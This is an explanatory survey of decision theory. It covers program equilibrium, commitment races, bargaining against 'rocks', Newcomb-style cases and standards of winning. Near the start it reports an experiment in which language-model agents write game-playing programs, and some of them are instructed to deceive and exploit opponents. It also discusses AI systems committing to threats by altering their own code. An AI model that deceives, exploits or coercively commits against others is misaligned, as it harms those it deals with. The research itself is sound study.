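Without step-by-step reasoning, Mistral Small got only 40.2% of the original programs right. The models as a group were significantly less accurate on strategies that randomise.

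This tests only the first of PrudentBot's two checks. CooperateBot and tit-for-tat both cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, so a model could score perfectly without being able to tell which of them it could safely exploit.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents submitted a new Python program that could read the other's program and played ten rounds of a game. Before writing the next one, each agent saw its opponent's last program and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and ten times in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can collect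 coins that give them one point but take two from the other player.

The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first stage, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat that respond to the opponent's past moves. Each program played ten rounds, so it could reward and punish without reading any code. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that models would find a program equilibrium in a one-shot game.

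The agents continued to study each other's code between stages. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found signs of a reaction to the opponent's previous program in 90.1% of the later programs. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. They and the pure score-maximisers took moderate advantage of the cooperative agents.

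Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population would evolve if the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population entirely of cooperative agents and one entirely of deceptive agents were both stable.

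## When knowing more about the opponent makes an agent do worse

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes two parachutists who have landed apart and need to meet. Each wants the other to do the walking. One announces over the radio that he is staying where he is, and that his radio can send messages but not receive them. The other can't bargain with someone who can't hear him, so he walks. A parachutist with a working radio would therefore gain by breaking its receiver.

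Free information cannot lower an agent's expected payoff in a game against nature, because the agent can always act as it would have without the information. In a game with other players, those players may know what the agent will learn and choose accordingly. The second parachutist loses because his companion knows that he will hear the message and respond sensibly to it.

### Games in which one player can look

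Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. She finds out exactly what he is about to do and then plays her best response. In one of their examples, the row player has this ability:

| | He plays Left | He plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **She plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

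Without simulation, he plays Left, because it pays him one more than Right whatever she does. She replies with Down and gets 2, while he gets 1. But if he expects her to simulate him before she moves, he does better with Right. She sees this and plays Up, which gives her 1 instead of 0, and he gets 2. Her payoff falls from 2 to 1. If simulation is free and optional, the equilibrium in which he plays Left remains alongside the new one. If she is paid any amount to simulate, however small, only the new one remains.

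The same thing happens in Chicken. If someone pays a driver to look, she always looks, which removes the equilibrium in which she goes straight and the other driver swerves. It also removes the mixed equilibrium, which is worse for both drivers than either of the others, so whether she ends up worse off depends on which equilibrium they would have played otherwise.

Knowing more about the opponent sometimes leaves both players worse off. Suppose two partners could build a successful business, and one of them would protect the profits with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail, so the other partner would never try to steal the money. If she could easily simulate his choice of password, she would steal the money, so he would refuse to start the business.

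Simulation helps when the only obstacle is that one side can't trust the other. In another example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If it cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it cheats, she loses her savings and the company gains $150,000, so she normally refuses. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which it cheats 7% of the time and she simulates it five times out of six, trusting it without checking the rest of the time. On average, she then gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

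*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this benefit can disappear if she can learn only how likely the AI is to cheat. In a similar game, the company can then lower the chance of cooperation to just over 83%, where she gains barely more from trusting the AI than from refusing. That gain doesn't cover the cost of checking, so she stops checking and refuses again. If she can also trust the AI with a smaller amount, the company must keep the chance of cooperation at about 88% to stop her from choosing that option, so she makes a profit.

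In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, being able to look never harms the player who can. The row player above does worse because she would rather accept 1 than punish him at her own expense. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the player who looks always gives her best response, and acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. If she instead had a policy of playing Down whatever she saw, and he knew it, he would play Left and she would get 2, but if he played Right anyway, she would get nothing.

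### An agent that works out the prediction

LDT agents can have policies like that, but a variant of Newcomb's problem called *agent simulates predictor* suggests that greater knowledge can hurt some of them too. In this variant, which Gary Drescher apparently devised, the predictor has only a small computer, while the agent has a huge one and a copy of the predictor's program.

1. The agent runs the program and learns what the predictor has forecast.
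2. It now treats the forecast as settled. Whether box B is full or empty, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but she can reason about it in outline. She realises that it will work out her forecast and take both boxes, so she leaves box B empty.
4. The agent leaves with $1,000.

An agent too weak to run the predictor's program could have taken one box and collected the million, provided the predictor reasoned correctly about it. The proof-searching agents described earlier can miss out on the million because they are able to work out the forecast. Once such an agent proves that the forecast is "two boxes", it can also prove that taking one box implies a payoff of nothing and that taking both implies $1,000.

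A similar problem arises in the demand game. Suppose a person knows little about a UDT agent except that it predicts people very well. He reasons that it will foresee his demand and give the best reply, so he demands $9. The agent simulates him, finds that he demands $9, and demands $1, so it gets less than he does even though it is the better predictor.

People disagree about whether the agent is at fault. Those who fault it find it unsatisfactory for an agent to lose money by being better at prediction. The agent could avoid the loss by choosing a policy before running the predictor's program. If its policy were to take one box whatever the calculation showed, and the predictor could tell, she would fill the box.

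Others blame the problem, because the predictor can foresee only agents that are simple enough for her computer, so the payoff depends on how the agent reasons as well as on what it chooses. One reply is to imagine a long series of such problems in which each predictor learns from the earlier rounds and comes to expect whatever the agent keeps doing, regardless of its source code. An agent that always takes both boxes would then keep finding box B empty when it could have collected a million each time, so the complaint against the agent seems justified.

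Yudkowsky denies that an updateless agent ever needs to stay ignorant, provided it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Martín Soto, who has studied how to extend updatelessness to mathematical facts, accepts this description but thinks the agent must still decide in advance, using the beliefs it has then, which calculations its actions may depend on. If it rules out too many, it is stuck with its first guesses, but if it rules out too few, others can exploit it.

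One proposed compromise is for an agent to be updateless about observations but to act on the result of every calculation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, though it may have to accept losing in the Agent Simulates Predictor problem. Soto replies that he would happily follow this rule if he were sure that everyone else did, but that others may prefer to exploit those who follow it.

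### Commitment races

The person who demanded $9 from the UDT agent did well because he didn't try to work out in detail what it would do. If both sides understand this, each has a reason not to examine the other closely. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen then.

He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out his steering wheel wins.

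In the game of Chicken, committing first means committing before learning of the other driver's commitment, regardless of who acts earlier in time. Suppose one driver thinks carefully about the other and realises that the other has committed to going straight. He then has to swerve, and would have done better to commit before he started thinking. The other driver can reason in the same way, so each hurries to commit while he still knows little. If both do so, they crash, and both end up worse off than if they had both waited.

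Kokotajlo worries especially about AI systems, which could make a binding commitment by altering their own code. He imagines two that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One objects to any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand above the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

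These definitions can lead to quite different splits. Suppose players A and B are dividing $10, but A has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each of them $5, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A $3.33 and B $6.67. If each player insists on the solution that gives him more, their claims add up to $11.67 and they get nothing.

A commitment is useless if the other side never learns of it. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay points out that a blindfolded driver can't see his opponent throw out the steering wheel, so the tactic fails against him. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replies that putting on a blindfold is much like a commitment, because the driver is binding himself to act on what he already believes.

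### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks races like this happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. He would apply the acceptance rule to a demand for $6, so the other side would do no better than if it had demanded $5, however early it had committed.

Derek Parfit had described a similar defence in 1984. In his example, two people share an island, and one of them always carries out his threats. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The victim can end this by openly becoming someone who ignores all threats, since threatening him would then achieve nothing. The victim wins despite committing himself second, because the threatener considers the victim's policy each time he decides whether to make a threat. But one day the threatener forgets that the victim has changed and threatens him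 over a coconut. The victim refuses, and the threatener sets off the bomb, which kills them both.

Wei Dai is less sure that a good solution exists. He says he has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he can't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to solve, and says he was describing properties a solution should have.

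### Why the other side need not respond

The acceptance rule deters a bargainer only if he takes it into account when choosing his demand. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* asks why the agent should expect him to do so. An agent that follows the rule doesn't let its policy depend on the other side's demands, to avoid being exploited. The bargainer can ignore the agent's policy for the same reason. He may expect many people to give in to an unconditional demand for $9, and think he would lose this advantage if he adjusted his demand to each person's policy.

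Soto raised a similar objection in reply to Yudkowsky. A bargainer who regards $9 as his fair share could check which share the agent regards as fair, and punish it more the further its view is from his own. An agent that responded to incentives would adopt his view. Each side is then trying to change the other's incentives, and each succeeds only if the other gives way.

Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently capable agents won't compete to be one step more sophisticated than each other. He would refuse any offer below $9 from an opponent who did try this. Soto points out that this refusal would cost him the dollar as well, and asks why most capable agents should adopt the same attitude.

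The philosophers Allan Gibbard and Edward McClennen had discussed a closely related way of reasoning. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, considers the rule of judging each strategy as though one had chosen first and the opponent would see the choice and give the best reply. Both philosophers reject this rule, since two drivers who follow it both go straight and crash. McClennen thought that game theory leads to it, because game theorists assume that rational players foresee each other's choices. Gibbard replies that this confuses two statements:

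- "If I am going to drive straight on, he expects me to." A driver can believe this if he is sure that both of them will work out what is rational.
- "If I were to drive straight on, he would expect me to." This may be false. If the rational choice is to swerve, the other driver expects him to swerve, and would be wrong about him if he went straight.

Gibbard compares the mistake to wishful thinking about a sum. A man has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect the money only if he ticks the correct total on a list. He is good at arithmetic, so he can be confident that whatever total he ticks will be right. It doesn't follow that ticking $130 would get him $130.

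An LDT agent relies on statements of the second kind, but it is right to do so only when the other side's prediction depends on what the agent's procedure outputs. The description of Newcomb's problem guarantees this dependence. But in Chicken, two drivers may each assume that the other will foresee his choice and give way, and if both go straight, both assumptions were wrong.

Gibbard also imagines two robots that can read each other's programs and do not use randomness. They play a game based on one that girls play in Ghana, in which one player tries to match the foot the other jumps on and the other tries to avoid a match. The robots can't both predict each other in time, because then both would win. Being the better predictor helps in that game, whereas in Chicken an agent can benefit from being predicted.

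### Two drivers with different expectations

DiGiovanni concludes that if two updateless agents both ignore each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken in which both choose at once. Each goes straight if his initial beliefs make it likely enough that the other will swerve, and the two may start with different beliefs. DiGiovanni gives no figures, but in Schwarz's version of the game, a driver gets 1 for going straight if the other swerves, −1 for giving way, and −10 if they crash.

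If a driver thinks the other will go straight with probability *q*, going straight has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q*. Swerving has an expected payoff of −*q*, so going straight is better if *q* is below 10%.

Suppose a hopeful driver puts *q* at 5%. He expects 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so he goes straight. A cautious driver who puts *q* at 20% expects −1.20 from going straight and −0.20 from swerving, so he swerves.

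| Drivers | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful and hopeful | Both go straight | −10, −10 |
| Hopeful and cautious | The hopeful driver goes straight and the cautious one swerves | 1, −1 |
| Cautious and cautious | Both swerve | 0, 0 |

Each hopeful driver makes the best choice given his beliefs. If one had looked at the other's commitment first, he would have lost 1 instead of 10. But if other drivers expect a driver to look, they have a reason to go straight.

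Making a fair demand does not remove the risk of getting nothing. Suppose a man in the demand game believes that 60% of people settle for $1, 30% insist on $5 and 10% insist on $9. He expects 0.6 × $9 = $5.40 from demanding $9 and 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 from demanding $5, so he demands $9. The woman he meets thinks that only 40% settle for $1 and 50% insist on $5. She expects $3.60 from demanding $9 and $4.50 from demanding $5, so she demands $5, and they both get nothing.

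If she can see his demand and follows the acceptance rule, she gets 55 cents on average and he gets $4.95. The rule may still not deter people like him. Even if nearly everyone followed it, anyone who thought that more than about one person in 80 always gives in would expect to get more by demanding $9 than by demanding $5.

### A rock with an ultimatum

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes about what to demand. It only has to decide before it looks at the other side's commitment.

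The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if demands clash. Each side commits to a share before looking. If the claims overlap, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it had left for the other, plus an amount equal to half of its own shortfall. If both claim $5.10 of the $10, each ends up with $4.70. The damage grows quickly as the claims rise, so that two claims of $6 leave each side with $2, and two claims of $6.67 leave them with almost nothing.

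An opponent might still turn himself into what the post calls "a rock with an ultimatum". The post's author at first thought that no intelligent being could do this convincingly enough for others to know before making their own commitments. A commenter replied, much as King's critic had, that refusing the rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If many rocks turn out to be former bargainers, people will start to suspect that every rock used to be one.

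Four days after publishing the post, its author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception for anyone who became a rock before knowing that the agent would do this. The agent would get something from these rocks instead of nothing, and the exception couldn't have encouraged them to become rocks. But then becoming a rock benefits anyone who does it without having worked out that it would, and the race may start again. The author still thinks the limits on punishment could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

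This exception resembles the earlier advice to concede to a rock whose maker never looked at anyone's policy. If a bargainer expects agents to follow that advice, he has a reason not to look at their policies. Refusals can deter him only if they would have changed what he expects of agents in general.

The 2025 author suggests one way this might happen. A simple mind can't simulate a complex one, but the complex mind's decision may rest on simpler reasoning that the simple mind can follow. A highly capable agent's refusal would then be relevant to a much less capable bargainer. This is only a suggestion so far, with no model of when the simple mind would get the answer right.

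### What might favour fair demands

If both sides have the same reason to ignore each other, something else must favour the agent that asks for a fair share. One candidate is the similarity between the agents, since two agents that reason the same way can't both expect to demand $9 and have the other accept $1.

The two agents don't need to be certain that they are alike to avoid a clash. In Schwarz's Chicken, the hopeful driver should swerve if he thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the other driver's choice must match his own. In the demand game, if everyone who reasons differently from the agent would settle for $1, the agent should still demand $5 rather than $9 when there is more than a 4/9 chance that its opponent reasons as it does. A much smaller chance of similarity is therefore enough to make an agent back down when a clash would be ruinous than when the two sides would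 only lose the deal.

DiGiovanni doubts that agents will be similar enough. Two agents may accept the same decision theory but model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different approximations. They may also have to bargain before they are very capable, or may have learned their habits against different opponents. An agent that expects others to give in also has a reason to make its reasoning less like theirs.

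Fair demands also succeed against more opponents. A demand for $5 succeeds against both people who insist on $5 and people who settle for $1, while a demand for $9 succeeds only against the second group. If nobody accepts less than they asked for, $5 is the better demand whenever the first group is more than 80% as large as the second. DiGiovanni accepts that greedy demands are generally riskier and doesn't expect them to be the norm. He adds that evolution tends to favour a taste for symmetrical division.

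Kokotajlo also expects that many agents will have learned or inherited defences against exploitation. Bullies would then waste resources on fights, and others might join forces against them. This is the best supported of the proposed advantages, since even people who take commitment races seriously accept it, but it depends on which agents are in the population. Kokotajlo does not think it solves the problem, and DiGiovanni warns that even a few agents with unusual values or beliefs might find bullying worth the risk.

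A bully also gains nothing by carrying out a threat against someone who has refused. Kokotajlo says an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, though it may still get hurt. DiGiovanni calls the claim about exploitation trivially true. He thinks an agent would probably make such dangerous commitments only if it had extreme values and little to lose, but a commitment can look worthwhile in advance and still end badly for everyone.

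Soto considers whether competition would weed out agents that commit too early. Such agents stake everything on their first beliefs and may be ruined, like gamblers who bet too much on each round. But agents that always adjust to others may lose their resources to bullies. He is unsure which kind would last longer.

More flexible commitments would prevent some disasters. An agent could promise to agree with each future partner on a shared picture of the situation and then apply a standard bargaining solution. It could also leave room for good arguments it has not yet heard. This would help two agents whose demands clash only because one had never considered the other's idea of fairness. Kokotajlo objects that an agent has to think about which exceptions to allow, and while thinking, it may discover a threat and make an exception for that too. Flexibility also doesn't help if one side deliberately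 ignores the other's demand in the hope of getting more.

DiGiovanni is more hopeful about agreements that make a clash less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call such an agreement a *safe Pareto improvement* if it leaves neither side worse off than it would have been without it, however the bargaining goes. For example, two drivers might agree to replace any collision with a fine. DiGiovanni doesn't regard these agreements as a complete solution either.

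## By what standard an agent wins or underperforms

An agent that takes the $1 left by a $9 rock ends up with $8 less than the rock, but nobody in its place could have got more. Whether it has done badly depends on what one compares it with. In the debate about LDT, people have used at least five standards, and they do not always make clear which one they mean:

- An agent should earn more than its opponent.
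- It should earn as much as any other agent would have earned in its seat.
- It should follow the best policy available to it.
- It should have the best average over a stated population of opponents.
- It should never do worse than a rock would.

### The same three matches under each standard

In the first match below, an LDT agent meets a rock that it knows to be natural and demands $1. In the second, it meets another LDT agent and each gets $5. In the third, it can't tell one rock from another and 20% of its opponents are responsive, so its policy is to concede to $9 rocks just under 5/9 of the time. It then meets a rock that would have been there anyway and refuses the dollar.

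| Standard | Takes $1 from a natural rock | Gets $5 from another LDT agent | Refuses a rock's $1 under its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the opponent | Loses, $1 to $9 | Draws | Draws, $0 to $0 |
| As much as anyone in the same seat | Passes | $4 short of a natural $9 rock | $1 short of a $1 rock |
| Best available policy | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Best average over a population | Depends on the population | Depends on the population | Passes, $1.44 against $1.00 for always conceding |
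| Never worse than a rock | Passes | Fails, unless an exception applies | Fails |

By the first standard, refusing the rock's dollar is an improvement, because it turns a defeat into a draw. That would make sense in a tournament where only rank counts, but an agent that just wants money has no reason to give up a dollar for a draw.

King uses the second standard, which faults the LDT agent in two of the matches. By his two-case proof, no agent passes it everywhere.

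Under the third standard, an agent doesn't underperform by missing money it could not have gotten, but the theories disagree about what an agent could have gotten. Yudkowsky and Soares point out a similar problem with dominance, where one act dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer checks for dominance while holding the prediction fixed, whereas an FDT agent holds fixed the link between the prediction and its choice. Each theory passes its own test, so Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare theories by how much utility they tend to achieve in practice.

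The fourth standard needs a population. For example, whether a natural $9 rock averages more than an LDT agent depends on how common such rocks are. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has FDT compete directly against other theories and argues for adopting whichever one best maximises expected utility. The outcome of any such contest depends on which games and rivals the programmer includes.

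### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every setting. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, and everyone else would miss out however well they chose. So they claim only that FDT appears superior in *fair problems*, which they informally describe as problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Arbital defines a fair problem as one whose payoffs depend only on the agent's choices and policies, and not directly on its algorithm.

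Arbital illustrates fairness with an alphabetising agent, which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If someone pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y, the problem is fair, because the payment doesn't depend on why the agent chose X. If the $10 is paid only to agents that chose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet, an agent that chose X for the money gets nothing. This second problem is unfair, because two agents that make the same choice can get different amounts. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition because the predictor doesn't care why someone takes one box.

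In the comments on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, Samin applies the definition to King's problem. He argues that if an opponent gives in to a demand for $9 when it comes from a rock but not when it comes from us, our payoff depends on our algorithm, so the problem is not fair. He compares it to a game that pays nothing to anyone who has ever implemented LDT and $100 to everyone else.

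King replies that if playing against an LDT agent is not a fair problem, then LDT should not count as a fair agent. Otherwise, he says, one could call a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race because it can beat all the tortoises. He suggests counting an agent X as allowable only if playing a given game against X is in the chosen class of allowable problems. The two-case proof then applies to every allowable agent.

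Samin can consistently accept this. An agent may do very well in problems that depend only on what it does, and yet, as an opponent, care about more than what the other agent does. But if he excludes LDT opponents for this reason, the claim that LDT does best in fair problems no longer covers bargaining between LDT agents, one of the main things people want the theory for.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. An FDT agent always loses this game, while a CDT agent might win. The game seems unfair to FDT, although the punishment depends only on the player's act. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with what a CDT agent would get in a game that punishes acting like a CDT agent. They don't know how to construct such equivalent games in general, but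 it is easy for King's problem. Each player faces a copy of itself, and the LDT agent then does better than the $9 rock.

Wolfgang Schwarz, the referee who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that anyone can define fairness without favoring one decision theory. A causal decision theorist can say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. An evidential decision theorist will read "depends" in terms of evidence, and on that reading EDT often outperforms FDT. Schwarz can, with difficulty, find a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

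Abram Demski, who works on UDT, makes a narrower claim in the comments on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He says UDT is optimal in single-player extensive-form games, where one agent may have to choose at several points with incomplete information. By optimal he means that its policy has the highest expected value given its starting beliefs. He adds that this doesn't address games with several players, so it doesn't settle what an LDT agent should get in the demand game.

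### An environment built to defeat a given procedure

A commenter on King's post gives a more general reason why no agent wins everywhere. For any decision procedure that a computer can run, someone can build an environment that predicts its output and does as much damage as possible. A simple version works like this:

1. The environment runs the procedure and finds out which action it will choose.
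2. It pays nothing for that action and $10 for any other.

The procedure gets nothing, while someone who picks at random averages $5 with two actions and $9 with ten. A procedure that randomises can reduce this loss, since the environment can then predict only each action's probability.

This shows that even a very capable agent does worse than a coin toss in some environment, but not that the agent chose badly. An agent that knew how the environment worked would still earn nothing no matter what its procedure output, so there was no better choice.

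The construction doesn't make all procedures equally good either. King distinguishes his result from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all search and optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Someone choosing between procedures can reasonably give little weight to environments that nobody is likely to build. King's problem is harder to dismiss as unlikely, because LDT agents may well meet each other.

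### The rock as a benchmark

Yudkowsky has proposed a more modest standard, which *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes and disputes. He thinks a rational agent should always do at least as well for itself as a rock, except against opponents who want to punish particular decision algorithms and will accept a loss to do so. His reasoning is that behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources, so an agent that is doing worse than a rock should just behave like one.

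Behaving like a rock does not help in King's problem, because the LDT opponent refuses imitators. Yudkowsky's exception may cover this case, since the opponent gives up $1 each time it refuses an imitator. But it refuses to discourage people from becoming rocks, and does not target LDT agents as such. If two LDT agents meet and each demands $5, neither pays anything to punish the other. The exception applies only if it also covers a cost the opponent would have paid if the agent had acted differently.

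Yudkowsky's example adds a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. The players can read each other's programs, or are politicians with a record of doing what they say. One of them could threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect. If the other gave in, the payoffs used earlier would give the threatener 3 and his victim 0. But he would have no reason to threaten a rock that always defects, because it can't give in. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should be able to accept offers that benefit both sides, such as moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but should respond to threats no more than a rock does.

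The 2025 post's author replies that he would have good reason to nuke a rock that always defects, because his other victims will go on surrendering if they see that people who turn themselves into rocks get nuked anyway. He is willing to accept "nuking the occasional rock" to achieve this. He has become a rock himself, one that always makes the threat and carries it out, and he asks whether an LDT agent would really let him destroy them both.

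The post gives no figures for how often he could do this and still benefit, but the earlier payoffs allow an estimate. If he gets 3 from everyone who surrenders and −100 from every rock, he does better on average than under mutual defection, which pays 1, only if rocks make up less than about 2% of the people he meets.

An LDT agent's answer depends on whether its policy could have affected his choice. If he would make and carry out the threat whatever anyone's policy was, the agent should surrender and get 0 instead of −100. If he chose this strategy after working out how the agent would respond, the acceptance rule applies. Mutual cooperation would give him 2, so the agent can surrender just under 102/103 of the time, or about 99%. He then averages about 1.97, which is less than he would get by cooperating. If he made the threat anyway, the agent would average about −1.

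His reply also shows that the benchmark is incomplete, because Yudkowsky doesn't specify which rock an agent has to match. Against this opponent, a rock that always defects gets −100, and a rock that always cooperates gets 0. An agent that ignores threats also gets −100, so it matches the defecting rock but does much worse than the cooperating one. Yudkowsky's exception doesn't clearly help, because this opponent nukes anyone who doesn't cooperate, whatever algorithm they use.

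One could fix the rock in advance. In the demand game, a $1 rock gets $1 from any opponent who demands $9 or less, so an agent would have to average at least $1 against such opponents. Some agents would miss even this low standard. An agent that refuses $9 rocks at random averages 78 cents when only 5% of its opponents are responsive.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers have long argued about winning as a standard in discussing Newcomb's problem. One-boxers tend to leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000, so one-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the two-boxer answers that it is not his fault if the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late for him to do anything about it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave a similar answer in 1978, as did David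 Lewis in 1981.

Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer but, as Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?*, deny that this is because one-boxers choose better. Suppose two people face the problem once a month for a year, and the predictor is always right. The one-boxer earns $12,000,000 and the two-boxer $12,000, but the two-boxer never has a full box in front of him. *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation in which the two-boxer complains to her rival that "you had more money in front of you". She eventually decides that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth it creates in the long run, not the wealth it ends up with.

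Philosophers call this the *opportunity defence*, and it has critics. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* compares it with stories in which a man acts of his own accord, but someone else would have made him act that way if he had shown any sign of doing otherwise. Many philosophers think the man has no opportunity to do anything else. The paper argues that anyone who agrees with them cannot use the opportunity defence.

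Ian Wells tried to turn the argument against EDT in 2019 with a case where, he claimed, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT although both have the same opportunities. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a decision problem in which this is true. Ahmed finds four decision problems that Wells's example might describe, and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each.

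Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, considers a different reversal, in which a predictor gives riches to people who choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. He concludes that the story contradicts itself. Once people believe that the predictor rewards them in advance for a certain choice, making that choice is good news, so EDT recommends it. LDT also recommends it if the reward depends on a prediction of what the agent's procedure will output. To make LDT agents poor, someone has to reward something other than their choices, such as having always been a fixed object.

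In King's problem, an LDT opponent demands only $1 from a natural $9 rock, which leaves the rock $9, but demands $5 from an LDT agent. The agent's best defence for getting less is the two-boxer's defence in Newcomb's problem, that the other party had more money available to it. People who reject this defence in Newcomb's problem need a reason to accept it here. They can say that a two-boxer would have found the million if his policy had been to take one box, while no policy would have got the LDT agent $9. A two-boxer will reply that he can't change what is in the box now, so the dispute returns to what counts as being able to get the money.

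### Bomb

MacAskill objects to FDT with a case called Bomb. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note explaining this. If she had predicted left, there would be no bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its actions again.

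CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. On MacAskill's account, an FDT agent takes the left box and burns. An agent whose policy is to take the left box nearly always finds it empty and dies only if the predictor makes a mistake, while an agent whose policy is to take the right box nearly always pays $100. The left-box policy looks better in advance unless the agent values its life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

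MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what situation it is in and what each act will bring, it should take the act with the highest payoff. An LDT agent also violates this principle when it refuses a dollar offered by a rock, because it was certain to get the dollar by accepting.

Demski replies that the decision is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have a definite idea of how agents get into it, and that the agent's score should include all the ways things could have gone. Other defenders compare the agent in Bomb to a gambler who lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and now calls it a bad bet.

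MacAskill finds it strange to judge a choice by beliefs the agent no longer has. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. By his earlier beliefs avocado is the better choice, yet he should obviously have hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by those earlier beliefs was to eat whichever he turned out to prefer. An updateless agent therefore uses what it has learned and chooses hummus, just as an agent that updates would. The two agents choose differently only in cases like Bomb, where what the agent would do after seeing something helps determine whether it sees it.

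Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, its choice shows only what the agent does when there is no bomb. In that case, the real agent's response to a visible bomb didn't affect the prediction, so UDT also recommends paying the $100. As with rocks, the right answer depends on which part of the agent's policy the other side examined.

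### Scoring a choice before or after the situation arises

The dispute about Bomb is largely about when to start counting an agent's gains and losses. The table scores three cases from both starting points. In the second, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer starts a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. The third case is the match above, where the agent can't tell rocks apart.

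| Case | Choice | Once the agent is in the situation | In advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Take the right box | Loses $100 | Loses about $100 |
| | Take the left box | Dies | Dies once in a trillion trillion times |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Loses $1,000 | Loses $1,000 |
| | Refuse | Loses $1,000,000 | Loses $900 on average |
| A $9 rock | Always concede | Gets $1 | Gets $1 on average |
| | Concede just under 5/9 of the time | Gets about $0.56 on average | Gets about $1.44 on average |

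The first choice in each pair is better when judged from inside the situation, but the second is better when judged in advance. FDT does not always favour refusal, since an agent should pay the blackmailer if she makes this mistake more than 0.1% of the time.

Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents if one averages over a population. But he thinks it is somewhat better to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

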